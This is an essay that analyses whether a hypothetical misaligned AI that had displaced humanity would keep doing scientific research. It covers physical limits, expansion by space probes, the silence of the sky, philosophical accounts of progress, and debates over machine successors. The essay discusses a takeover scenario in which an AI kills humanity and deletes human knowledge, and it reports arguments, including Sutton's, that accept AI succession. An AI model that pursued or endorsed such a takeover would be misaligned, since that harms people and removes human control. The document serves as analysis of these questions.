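In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a computer running at that temperature on the Sun's entire output could erase at most about 10⁴⁷ bits a second, whatever its design. An AI could erase more bits with the same energy by running its computers colder. It could also use reversible circuits, which erase very little, so Landauer's bound limits calculation less strictly than it limits erasure.

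Other technologies are closer to their physical limits. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) plan a launch of space probes, assuming that solar collectors deliver a third of the energy that reaches them and that launchers turn half of what they receive into motion. Perfecting both could cut the sunlight needed by a factor of six, and no later discovery could improve on that. They also cite a demonstration that stored 6 × 10²⁰ bits per gram of DNA. The most compact storage medium they consider reasonably imaginable, a diamond with two kinds of carbon atom as its ones and zeros, would hold only about 80 times as much per gram.

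A plan can still be improved after each of its parts has reached its limit. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes each head for a single galaxy. They note that aiming at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there might save a further factor of a hundred or a thousand, with no improvement to the launcher. But a goal measured in matter has a limit under any plan, because the speed of light and cosmic expansion restrict the AI to a finite amount of matter. If it already expected to turn 99% of that matter into paperclips, all future science could raise the total by only about 1%.

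Mathematics has no such limit. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. There are also infinitely many provable theorems. Much of basic science is inexhaustible in practice too. A chain of 100 amino acids, a fairly small protein, can have about 10¹³⁰ sequences, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. An AI could never make them all, and knowing the final laws of physics wouldn't by itself tell it how each one behaves, just as knowing the rules of chess doesn't tell you how every game goes.

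A technologically mature civilization could therefore still have things to learn, but almost none of them would be useful for building things. A paperclip AI would stop doing research at that point, while an AI whose final goal was discovery would continue for as long as it had energy. The physical limits also hold only if today's physics is right about them. Bostrom allows that a superintelligence might exploit undiscovered physical phenomena, which an AI could look for only by doing more research.

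### Why growth cannot stay exponential

Physical limits rule out steady percentage growth over long periods. Robin Hanson pointed out in a 2009 blog post, *Limits to Growth*, that an economy that doubled every 15 years would grow by a factor of about 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years, while the Milky Way contains only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Holden Karnofsky made the same argument in *This Can't Go On* (2021) with a slower rate of 2% a year. After 8,200 years, the world economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size, so each atom in the galaxy would have to support several economies as large as today's.

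Some kinds of value can grow without more matter, since a better song needs no more atoms than a worse one, but it is hard to believe that a song could become 10⁷⁰ times better. An AI that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible would still be limited by matter, because each paperclip needs atoms.

An automated economy that grew only by building more machines would reach the limit much sooner. Everything people have made weighs about 10¹⁵ kilograms. If that mass grew by 10% a year, it would equal the mass of the Sun in about 370 years and that of all the stars and gas in the Milky Way in about 630. Light takes far longer than 630 years to cross the galaxy, so growth would have to slow long before then. Within a few centuries, the AI's supply of matter would depend on how fast its probes could travel.

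### How much research would be worth doing

A simple model illustrates how an AI might divide its resources under these limits. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. The AI has resources *R* and spends *x* of them on research. It uses the rest for production, with an efficiency *e*(*x*) that depends on how much research it has done:

**Output = (R − x) × e(x)**

Suppose first that efficiency *e* cannot exceed 1 and that each unit of research removes the same fraction of the remaining inefficiency, so that *e* = 1 − exp(−*x*/*k*) after *x* units. The constant *k* measures how hard the field is, and every *k* units of research remove about 63% of the remaining inefficiency. The best choice of *x* is then as follows.

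| Resources | Best amount of research | Share of resources | Output as a share of *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10*k* | 2.2*k* | 22% | 69% |
| 1,000*k* | 6.9*k* | 0.7% | 99.2% |
| 1,000,000*k* | 13.8*k* | 0.001% | 99.998% |

An AI with 100,000 times the resources does only about six times as much research. It has no reason to do more, because one good design can serve every factory it has. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, the key property of ideas is that everyone can use them at the same time. The AI stops after its 13.8*k* of research unless it acquires more resources.

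Now suppose that there is no ceiling and efficiency keeps rising as a power of research, so that *e* = *xᵃ*. The best share of resources to devote to research is then *a*/(1 + *a*), whatever the size of *R*. If *a* is 0.1, ten times as much research raises efficiency by only 26%, but the AI should still devote 9% of its resources to research. If *a* were about one third, as the cube-root pattern in the US data would imply, the share would be a quarter.

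Whether returns have a ceiling matters much more than how fast they diminish. For goals measured in paperclips, a ceiling seems close to certain, because an AI can't turn more than 100% of the available matter into paperclips. But returns that are approaching a ceiling can look almost identical, for a long time, to returns that will keep growing ever more slowly. An AI partway through its research could easily mistake one for the other, and the record of human science wouldn't help it decide.

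Growth in resources would keep some research going even under a ceiling. In the first case, the best total amount of research rises by about 2.3*k* each time resources grow tenfold. If the AI's territory were a sphere whose edge moved outward at constant speed, its volume would grow with the cube of time. The AI would then have reason to do about as much research between years 1,000 and 10,000 as between years 10,000 and 100,000. Because the second period is ten times as long, the average annual rate would fall to about a tenth. An AI that planned ahead would do more of this research early, since a discovery can improve every factory built after it.

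The model also assumes that the AI knows the curve. If the AI instead saw a one-in-a-million chance that it had overlooked a discovery that would double its output, it could justify using almost a millionth of its resources to search for it. An AI with four billion galaxies could therefore devote about 4,000 of them to research that would most likely find nothing. Like the cheesecake eater in *If Anyone Builds It*, such an AI would stop only after an immense amount of exploration.

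### Expansion with no further discoveries

Armstrong and Sandberg, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, give the most detailed account of how a civilization could spread with a fixed set of techniques. They use what they call exploratory engineering, which means working out what is compatible with known physics and could plausibly be built one day. They assume that technology can eventually do anything that nature does, and that machines can automate any task. An acorn weighs a gram or more and builds a large structure from its surroundings, so they consider a 30-gram self-copying machine reasonable. As an upper limit, they take a 500-ton design from 1980 that needed 500 years to copy itself.

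The energy would come from the Sun. Machines on Mercury would start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use a tenth of the power to launch material into space. Other machines would turn this material into mirrors and collectors that orbit the Sun and beam energy back, speeding up the mining. Even if each batch took five years to process and place, the machines would dismantle the whole planet in about 31 years, with most of the digging in the last four.

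A swarm of collectors that size could then launch probes at every galaxy within range. Each probe carries a rocket to slow down on arrival, and the type of rocket determines how fast the probe can travel.

| Rocket for slowing down | Speed, as a share of light speed | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram machine | Launch time, 500-ton machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
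| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The times assume that the launch uses all the power from the swarm. They include two probes for each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, in case some collide with dust. The fission figures are the least certain, as Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge, because they need a reactor that extracts 90% of the theoretical energy. Nobody has built a machine of any size that can copy itself using only raw rock. The calculation shows that energy would not be the obstacle, but it can't show how hard the machine would be to invent.

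Research before launch would greatly help an AI that wanted territory. Going from fission to antimatter rockets multiplies the number of galaxies within reach by about 36. No later improvement in speed could match that, because the probes would already be moving at 99% of the speed of light. Shrinking the machine from 500 tons to 30 grams would save at most 11,400 years on a journey of billions of years. An AI could therefore have strong reasons to work on propulsion for a few centuries, but little reason to continue after that.

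In Bostrom's account of how growth might go after that, the AI gains resources at a rate that rises with the square of time while it fills its home planet, then in spurts as it reaches nearby planets and stars. As it spreads through the flat disc of the Milky Way, the rate rises only in proportion to time. Growth becomes irregular again among the nearest galaxies, and later the rate rises with the square of time once more. Growth falls to zero when the expansion of the universe carries the remaining galaxies away faster than any probe can follow. Armstrong and Sandberg's version has fewer steps because their probes fly directly to distant galaxies instead of hopping between neighbours. They think two or three generations of probes could reach nearly every star.

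The forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence would probably reach technological maturity much faster than it could settle the reachable universe. It offers no calculation, but the timescales make the claim plausible for technologies that can only be improved up to a limit. The civilization would then make all its interesting discoveries early and spend most of its history on expansion and maintenance.

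Cosmic expansion would also reduce the value of any late discovery. Gravity holds clusters of galaxies together, but the clusters drift apart until no signal can pass between them. A discovery made in one cluster after that could help only that cluster. 80,000 Hours' interview with Sandberg raises a similar problem for human descendants, who would one day be too scattered to coordinate and might want to settle some things beforehand. An AI facing the same problem would have good reason to finish its research while it could still share the results.

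### Civilizations that optimize instead of spreading

The astronomer Milan Ćirković disputes the assumption that advanced civilizations expand. *Against the Empire* (2008) contrasts an "empire-state" that keeps taking territory with a "city-state" that stays compact and tries to use its resources as efficiently as possible. He thinks the urge to colonize reflects human biology and history, and that a civilization that was no longer biological would care more about efficiency, above all in computing.

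The distance between stars gives his view some support. A signal takes more than four years to reach the nearest star. A mind that thought a million times as fast as a person would experience that delay as more than four million years, so it could hardly treat a computer there as part of itself. A single mind that wanted to think as well as possible might prefer to stay physically small.

But total output is efficiency multiplied by size. Two perfect computers do twice as much as one, and paperclip factories can operate without communicating with each other. An AI that prefers optimizing would stay at home only if its goal were limited or required everything to be close together. Even then, it might have uses for distant matter, like the AI that cares only about its home planet.

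Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett reach a similar conclusion from research on cities in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (2022). Urban outputs such as wages and patents rise faster than population. If growth feeds on itself in this way, the equations reach infinity in a finite time, but in practice the city runs out of something first. An innovation can reset the process, but each crisis comes sooner than the one before. If output rises as population to the power 1.15, for instance, a population ten times as large has about 29% less time until the next crisis. Wong and Bartlett suggest that a civilization as connected as a single city will eventually fail to innovate in time and collapse, unless it recognizes the danger and chooses stability over growth. Such a stable civilization would be hard to see from a distance.

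On this argument, a growing civilization has to keep doing research unless it finds a way to need less of it. The argument extrapolates a long way from human cities, where people move in, compete for status and have children without asking anyone's permission. A single AI in control could choose to grow more slowly and keep expanding at that rate. A group of rival AIs would fit the argument better, since none of them could safely slow down on its own.

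### Civilizations that wait

An AI might also stop nearly everything for a time and resume later. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković proposed this in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) as a possible reason why nobody has seen any aliens. Under Landauer's bound, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling. The radiation that fills space is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and will eventually fall to around 10⁻³⁰ degrees. A civilization could explore, secure its territory and then go dormant until the universe is that cold. With the energy it had saved, it might be able to do about 10³⁰ times as much computing as it could now.

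Dormancy would suit an AI whose final goal was to calculate digits of pi, because computation can take less energy at lower temperatures. An AI whose final goal was to make paperclips would gain very little, since waiting for colder conditions would not give it more metal.

Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel published a serious objection in 2019, arguing that Landauer's bound applies as the proposal requires only if a computer must dump its waste heat into the background radiation. Today's universe contains many other systems that are far from equilibrium and could absorb one bit of disorder for each bit erased. A civilization could use these at any time, and waiting for the universe to cool would not improve that rate, so aliens that wanted to compute would not need to sleep.

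A dormant AI would also lose resources, because stars burn fuel whether or not anybody is using the light, and galaxies keep drifting out of reach. To prevent this, it would have to put out the stars and gather in the matter before going dormant, which would be highly conspicuous.

### What an empty sky can show

If expansion is so easy, we might expect to see other civilizations expanding. Armstrong and Sandberg reversed their calculation to find how many galaxies could have sent probes that would have reached us by now. They found about 2.6 million galaxies for probes that left two billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million for probes that left five billion years ago at 99% of light speed.

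If expanding civilizations arise at random, and we would expect three of them to have launched probes at half light speed from those 2.6 million galaxies by two billion years ago, the chance that none did is only 5%. Assuming we would have noticed their arrival, an empty sky therefore suggests that such civilizations were rarer than about one in 860,000 galaxies. The reason could be that life seldom begins, that civilizations destroy themselves early, or that nearly all of them prefer to stay at home. According to a comment on the calculation quoted by SciTechDaily, the last explanation would require that not one civilization across billions of galaxies and billions of years was an exception.

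Even this much assumes that we are typical observers. If expanding civilizations use up the planets they reach, nobody like us would evolve in their territory, so anyone like us who looks for them will find none nearby. Looking at distant galaxies partly avoids this problem. In 2015, Roger Griffith and colleagues searched infrared images of about 100,000 galaxies for waste heat from galaxy-wide industry, and none appeared to be giving off more than 85% of its starlight as waste heat. But the light from those galaxies is old, and a civilization expanding very fast would arrive soon after the first light that could reveal it. Probes that left a galaxy a billion light-years away at 99% of the speed of light would reach us only about ten million years after that light.

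The galaxy's silence counts against the idea that misaligned AI caused it by destroying most alien civilizations. Such machines would be as able to expand as their makers, and would often have a stronger motive to do so. The explanation works only if the machines usually break down or stay at home.

Astronomical observations provide almost no evidence about whether such machines would keep doing research. We would see a civilization that filled a thousand galaxies with a design it never improved, but not one that spent a billion years on mathematics around a single dim star.

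## Whether research without people would count as progress

Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips has displaced humanity and does mathematics on an enormous scale. It proves every theorem that helps it make paperclips, such as results about packing crates, scheduling factories and modelling molten steel. It deletes everything else, including human work it has no use for, such as Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Whether this is progress is a separate question from whether it is good, just as an army can make progress towards a city it has no right to attack.

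Progress means that a later stage is better than an earlier one by some standard, as the philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002). He thinks the standard for science is success in seeking knowledge or truth, and he treats technological and social progress as possible consequences. On this view, a discovery that benefits nobody can still be scientific progress. But philosophers disagree about what counts as success in seeking knowledge. They developed their accounts with human scientists in mind, so applying them to machines takes some extrapolation.

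### Getting closer to the truth

Niiniluoto's own view, which he defends in *Optimistic realism about scientific progress* (2017), is that science progresses when its theories become more truthlike. An answer is more truthlike if it comes close to the truth and if it rules out possibilities that are far from the truth. One of his measures is:

**Truthlikeness = 1 − (a × nearest error + b × total error)**

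The nearest error is the distance between the truth and the closest possibility the answer allows. The total error is the sum of the distances from the truth to all the possibilities the answer allows, divided by the same sum for all the candidates. The weights *a* and *b* reflect how much each kind of error matters.

Suppose the AI knows that a crate holds between 1 and 10 boxes of paperclips, and the true maximum is 8. The table uses weights of 0.6 and 0.3, and measures the nearest error as a fraction of the widest possible gap, which is 9 boxes.

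| The AI's answer | Truthlikeness |
|---|---|
| "2" | 0.54 |
| "Between 1 and 10" | 0.70 |
| "9" | 0.92 |
| "8 or 9" | 0.99 |
| "8" | 1.00 |

An AI that moves from "between 1 and 10" to "9" makes progress, even though "9" is false. Moving to "2" leaves it worse off than admitting that it didn't know.

Niiniluoto's measure compares an answer with the truth, regardless of who believes it, so it does not seem to require a conscious knower. He also distinguishes real progress from estimated progress, so a step can be progress without anyone realizing it. But he assumes that scientists publish their results and that we judge a contribution against what the scientific community already knew. Copies of an AI that shared an archive could plausibly be such a community, whether or not they were conscious.

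Theorems follow from axioms the AI already accepts, so proving them might not seem to bring it closer to the truth. The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom raised a similar problem about physics in 2015. He imagined physicists who had found the most truthlike theory possible in their area but could still use it to make new predictions. Niiniluoto replies that scientists don't know all the consequences of their theories, so each prediction is a new problem to solve. The same reply works for an AI that has to search for its proofs.

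If the AI deletes a theorem it has just proved, it is back where it started on that problem. Deleting the last copy of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would be worse, because it would undo progress that people had made. Niiniluoto measures progress separately for each problem, so the AI could be advancing on a problem about crates while going backwards in number theory.

### Accumulating knowledge

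Alexander Bird (2007), in *What is Scientific Progress?*, argues that scientific progress is the accumulation of scientific knowledge. Since knowledge requires justification as well as truth, a lucky guess doesn't count. If a storage fault turned a false formula in the AI's archive into a true one, the archive would be more truthlike, but the AI wouldn't know anything new. Rowbottom (2010), in *What scientific progress is not*, argues against Bird that changes in belief can be progress even when unjustified. The dispute hardly affects the theorem-proving AI, because a valid proof is about the strongest justification possible.

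It is less clear whether a machine without experience can know anything. A mathematician in a dreamless sleep still knows her theorems, so knowledge does not require experience at every moment, but it may still require experience at some time, which she has when she is awake. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, could say that the AI believes a theorem if it draws conclusions from the theorem and relies on it when designing a factory. John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) argues that running a program is never enough for understanding. Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. If Searle is right, the AI could have an archive full of correct proofs and not understand any of them.

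Bird's later paper *Social Knowing* (2010) suggests a way around this problem. He describes a scientist who publishes a discovery and dies. Everyone who read the paper then dies or forgets it, until years later another researcher finds it through an index. Bird argues that science had this knowledge all along, even when no individual did. An archive that the AI's copies search and use is similar in some ways. However, in Bird's example a person makes the discovery and another person later finds it, while the AI's archive might involve no people at all.

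On Bird's account, an episode of science is progressive if it ends with more knowledge than it began with. Applying this to an AI that also deletes knowledge requires comparing the amount gained with the amount lost, and there is no agreed unit for comparing, for example, a billion new theorems about crates with the loss of most of number theory.

### Growing understanding

The philosopher Finnur Dellsén proposed in 2016 that science progresses when understanding increases, where understanding something means grasping how to explain and predict it correctly. He thinks understanding can increase without new knowledge, as with Einstein's explanation of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. Scientists can also gain knowledge without understanding, such as by recording a statistical correlation that is only a coincidence.

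"Grasping" may suggest a conscious feeling of insight, but if it is just the ability to explain and predict, a machine without conscious experience could have it. The AI's habit of deleting things is a more serious problem. A factory can use a theorem without its proof, so the AI might save storage by keeping billions of results and deleting the reasoning behind them. It would still have reliable facts about crates and steel, but much less idea of why they were true. It might keep some proofs in case conditions changed and it needed to adapt the results.

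Dellsén's more recent version, in *The Noetic Approach*, makes the absence of people matter more. On this version, progress consists in making information publicly available so that relevant members of society can understand more. Whether the AI makes progress then depends on whether its copies are members of a society. If only people can be members, progress ends when the last person dies, however much the AI discovers. Rival AIs that kept their findings secret might also fail to make progress, even if each understood a great deal. Niiniluoto objects that informing people outside science is an important consequence of research but not part of scientific progress itself.

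### Solving problems

Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan defined progress by the problems that science solves, without requiring its theories to be true. Laudan's measure is roughly:

**Effectiveness = solved problems − anomalies and conceptual difficulties**

Larry Laudan measures scientific progress by the problems a theory solves, minus the anomalies and conceptual problems it generates, with each weighted by its importance. An anomaly is a problem that the theory can't solve but a rival can. A theory solves a problem if the statement of the problem follows from the theory, so a machine without experience could make progress in this sense. Bird objects that this approach also counts false solutions as progress. In the fourteenth century, Nicole Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds, and further false solutions derived from the same false theory would count as progress.

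In the paperclip AI's case, it is hard to say which problems are important. Kuhn recognized that when scientists adopt a new theory, they may abandon problems the old one had solved because they no longer consider them relevant. Philosophers call these "Kuhn-losses". Suppose human mathematicians had solved 100 equally important problems, ten of which help with paperclips. The AI solves 50 more that help with paperclips and discards the 90 solutions it can't use. The number of important problems solved has then risen from 10 to 60 by the AI's standards, but fallen from 100 to 60 by the mathematicians' standards.

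Some philosophers use more practical standards. The statistician Leonard Savage thought that accepting a hypothesis meant deciding to act as if it were true. On that approach, the decision-maker's practical gains measure progress, so the AI could measure its scientific progress in paperclips. In 2014, Heather Douglas defined progress as an increased capacity to predict, control, manipulate and intervene. Niiniluoto objects that views like these reduce scientific progress to technological progress. The example supports his objection, since the AI could get better at controlling steel every year while its knowledge of mathematics shrank.

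In Yafeng Shan's version, science progresses when it proposes more useful research problems and solutions, where "useful" means that researchers can use them again in further investigation. They can be useful in this sense without helping a factory. The AI might delete a theorem because it had no effect on the price of steel, even though the theorem would have opened up a new field. On most of these accounts, discarding knowledge is a bigger obstacle to progress than lacking experience.

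### The case for machine successors

Even if the AI's research is progress, it might not be worth having. Some thinkers are optimistic that it would be, because they see intelligent machines as humanity's heirs. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the classic case in *Mind Children* (1988). He pointed out that people already keep much of their culture outside their genes, in libraries and computers, but that the culture still needs people to maintain it. He argued that once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, they could pass that culture from one generation to the next. Moravec also thought the present arrangement was wasteful, because much of what we painstakingly learn dies with us, even though our genes usually survive in our children and relatives.

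The paperclip AI would be a poor heir by this standard, since it would discard most of what humanity passed on to it. Moravec accepted that machines would take humanity's place, but he expected them to become conscious in a way comparable to people, so he was not defending a civilization without conscious experience.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2023 talk *AI Succession* that people should prepare for machine successors instead of resisting them. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he gives four reasons to think that AI, or people enhanced by AI, will inevitably take over:

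- No government or organization can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

Besides his reasons to expect succession, Sutton gives reasons to feel positive about it, though he accepts that it could turn out well or badly. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and he thinks building intelligence would be a great success in that effort. He also sees AI as the fourth great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life. Living things can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could understand and deliberately change their own design. In the abstract of another talk, *The future of AI*, he recommends meeting this change with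 "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

Sutton thinks we can choose to see these machines as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to be horrified by them. He argues that humanity's record is far from perfect, and that we shouldn't feel that being here first entitles us to control the future. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he believes it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

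Patel replied that kinship isn't enough, since the Nazis were human and we would still be very worried if we expected the next generation to be Nazis. Similarly, someone in tsarist Russia might have wanted change and still had good reason to ask what kind before supporting a revolution. Patel suggested that people should try to give AIs good values, as parents do with children, without planning their whole lives. Sutton doubted that there are values everyone can agree on, but he agreed that parents try to teach general principles and added that change should be voluntary.

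That condition rules out the paperclip takeover, which nobody agreed to. Sutton also favours "decentralized cooperation", and the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) quotes him as saying that both AI and human flourishing could come from it. A single AI that killed everyone and ruled alone would be almost the opposite. His point about entitlement is a good reply to people who want things to stay as they are, but a much weaker one to those who object that the future might contain nobody.

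### Brilliant research with nobody to benefit

Bostrom had classed a wealthy civilization of unconscious machines as a flawed realization, and in *Superintelligence* (2014) he suggested how one might arise. In a competitive economy, specialized programs could take over more and more of the work because they do it more efficiently. If none of those programs is conscious, the result could be what he called "a Disneyland without children".

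Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Losing the Future*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, that a superintelligence would probably create something like a region of space ten thousand light years in radius where machines collect the energy of every star and nobody is happy about it. Their main argument is that a feature of minds is likely to exist in the distant future only if something wants it there. An AI that wanted titanium cubes would have no reason to make itself conscious. If it was already conscious, it might remove its consciousness to become more efficient.

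Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the chess computer Deep Blue would not have played better if its designers had given it pleasure and pain. Like their example of Stockfish, this is weak evidence about an AI that does original science. They acknowledge they don't know whether the most efficient kind of reflection is conscious. They put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50%, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences lower still.

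They don't think happiness alone would be enough either. They would consider it a tragedy, compared with what might have been, if an AI filled the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, all at maximum pleasure forever. They want a future in which people care about one another and live varied lives. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters would disagree with them about the tiny brains, but could still agree that a universe of paperclips with no one in it would be a terrible waste.

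An AI civilization could also be worse than one without consciousness. In 2017, Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor warned that a superintelligence indifferent to suffering might create huge numbers of workers that could feel pain, if pain were an efficient way to control them. If the paperclip AI's theorem provers suffered whenever a proof failed, its research would be horrible but would still count as progress on most of the accounts above.

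One could still argue that knowledge is valuable even if nobody experiences it. G. E. Moore made a similar claim about beauty in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He imagined two worlds that nobody would ever see, one extremely beautiful and the other a heap of filth, and thought it better for the beautiful one to exist. By 1912, in *Ethics*, he had concluded that nothing could be good in itself unless it included some consciousness. The case for unread theorems seems weaker than the case for unseen beauty. A theorem is true whether or not anyone proves it, so the AI adds only a record of the proof, and the paperclip AI keeps that record only if it helps the factories.

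### Why the value depends on the successor

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, took a middle position in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018). He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. The paperclip AI would fail this test, but he thinks some AIs that don't share our goals would pass. He also thinks that working out which ones would pass is an important and neglected problem.

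Christiano separates two questions that people often confuse: whether an AI can suffer or flourish, in which case we should treat it well, and whether we would be glad to see its preferences satisfied. A conscious AI that wanted only to make paperclips might deserve our compassion but still be a terrible choice to run the universe. Christiano thinks the long-run future depends mostly on the AI's preferences, because they determine how it uses the universe's resources.

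Christiano argues that comparing AI to a corporation is as accurate as comparing it to a child, as people who are happy to hand it the future often do. He imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximizing something like profit. He also worries that companies will design AIs to seem sympathetic, which would make it harder to tell which ones would be good successors.

In his best example of a good successor, which is deliberately strange, people simulate the evolution of another civilization and test whether its members are kind, including whether they would offer their own world to others in a similar way. If they pass, handing them our world might be better than risking extinction. He relies partly on the golden rule, since we would want such a civilization to treat us the same way. When he wrote the post, he guessed that unaligned successors could recover about 25% of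 the expected value we would lose by failing to align AI. He thought further reflection might lower that figure to zero or raise it above 90%.

Using paperclips as the example may bias the discussion. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the stereotype of a paperclip-making AI helps explain why many people expect futures controlled by unaligned AIs to have very little value. An AI trained on human writing might have much more recognizable interests. If it enjoyed mathematics, kept the human library and shared its discoveries with other conscious AIs, most objections to the paperclip AI's research would not apply. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad) adds that human preferences are not obviously the right standard for AI, since some people are sadists. This is a reason not to assume every unfamiliar goal is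 bad, but it doesn't show that making paperclips is valuable.

Even so, Christiano would strongly prefer an aligned AI to a successor that is probably good. An aligned AI would let people keep thinking about what they want, while handing over the universe would be irreversible. His test also mostly concerns what an AI would do with other stars and galaxies, not what would happen to people on Earth. A conscious AI that loved mathematics might use those galaxies wonderfully, but killing eight billion people to get them would still be a terrible wrong.
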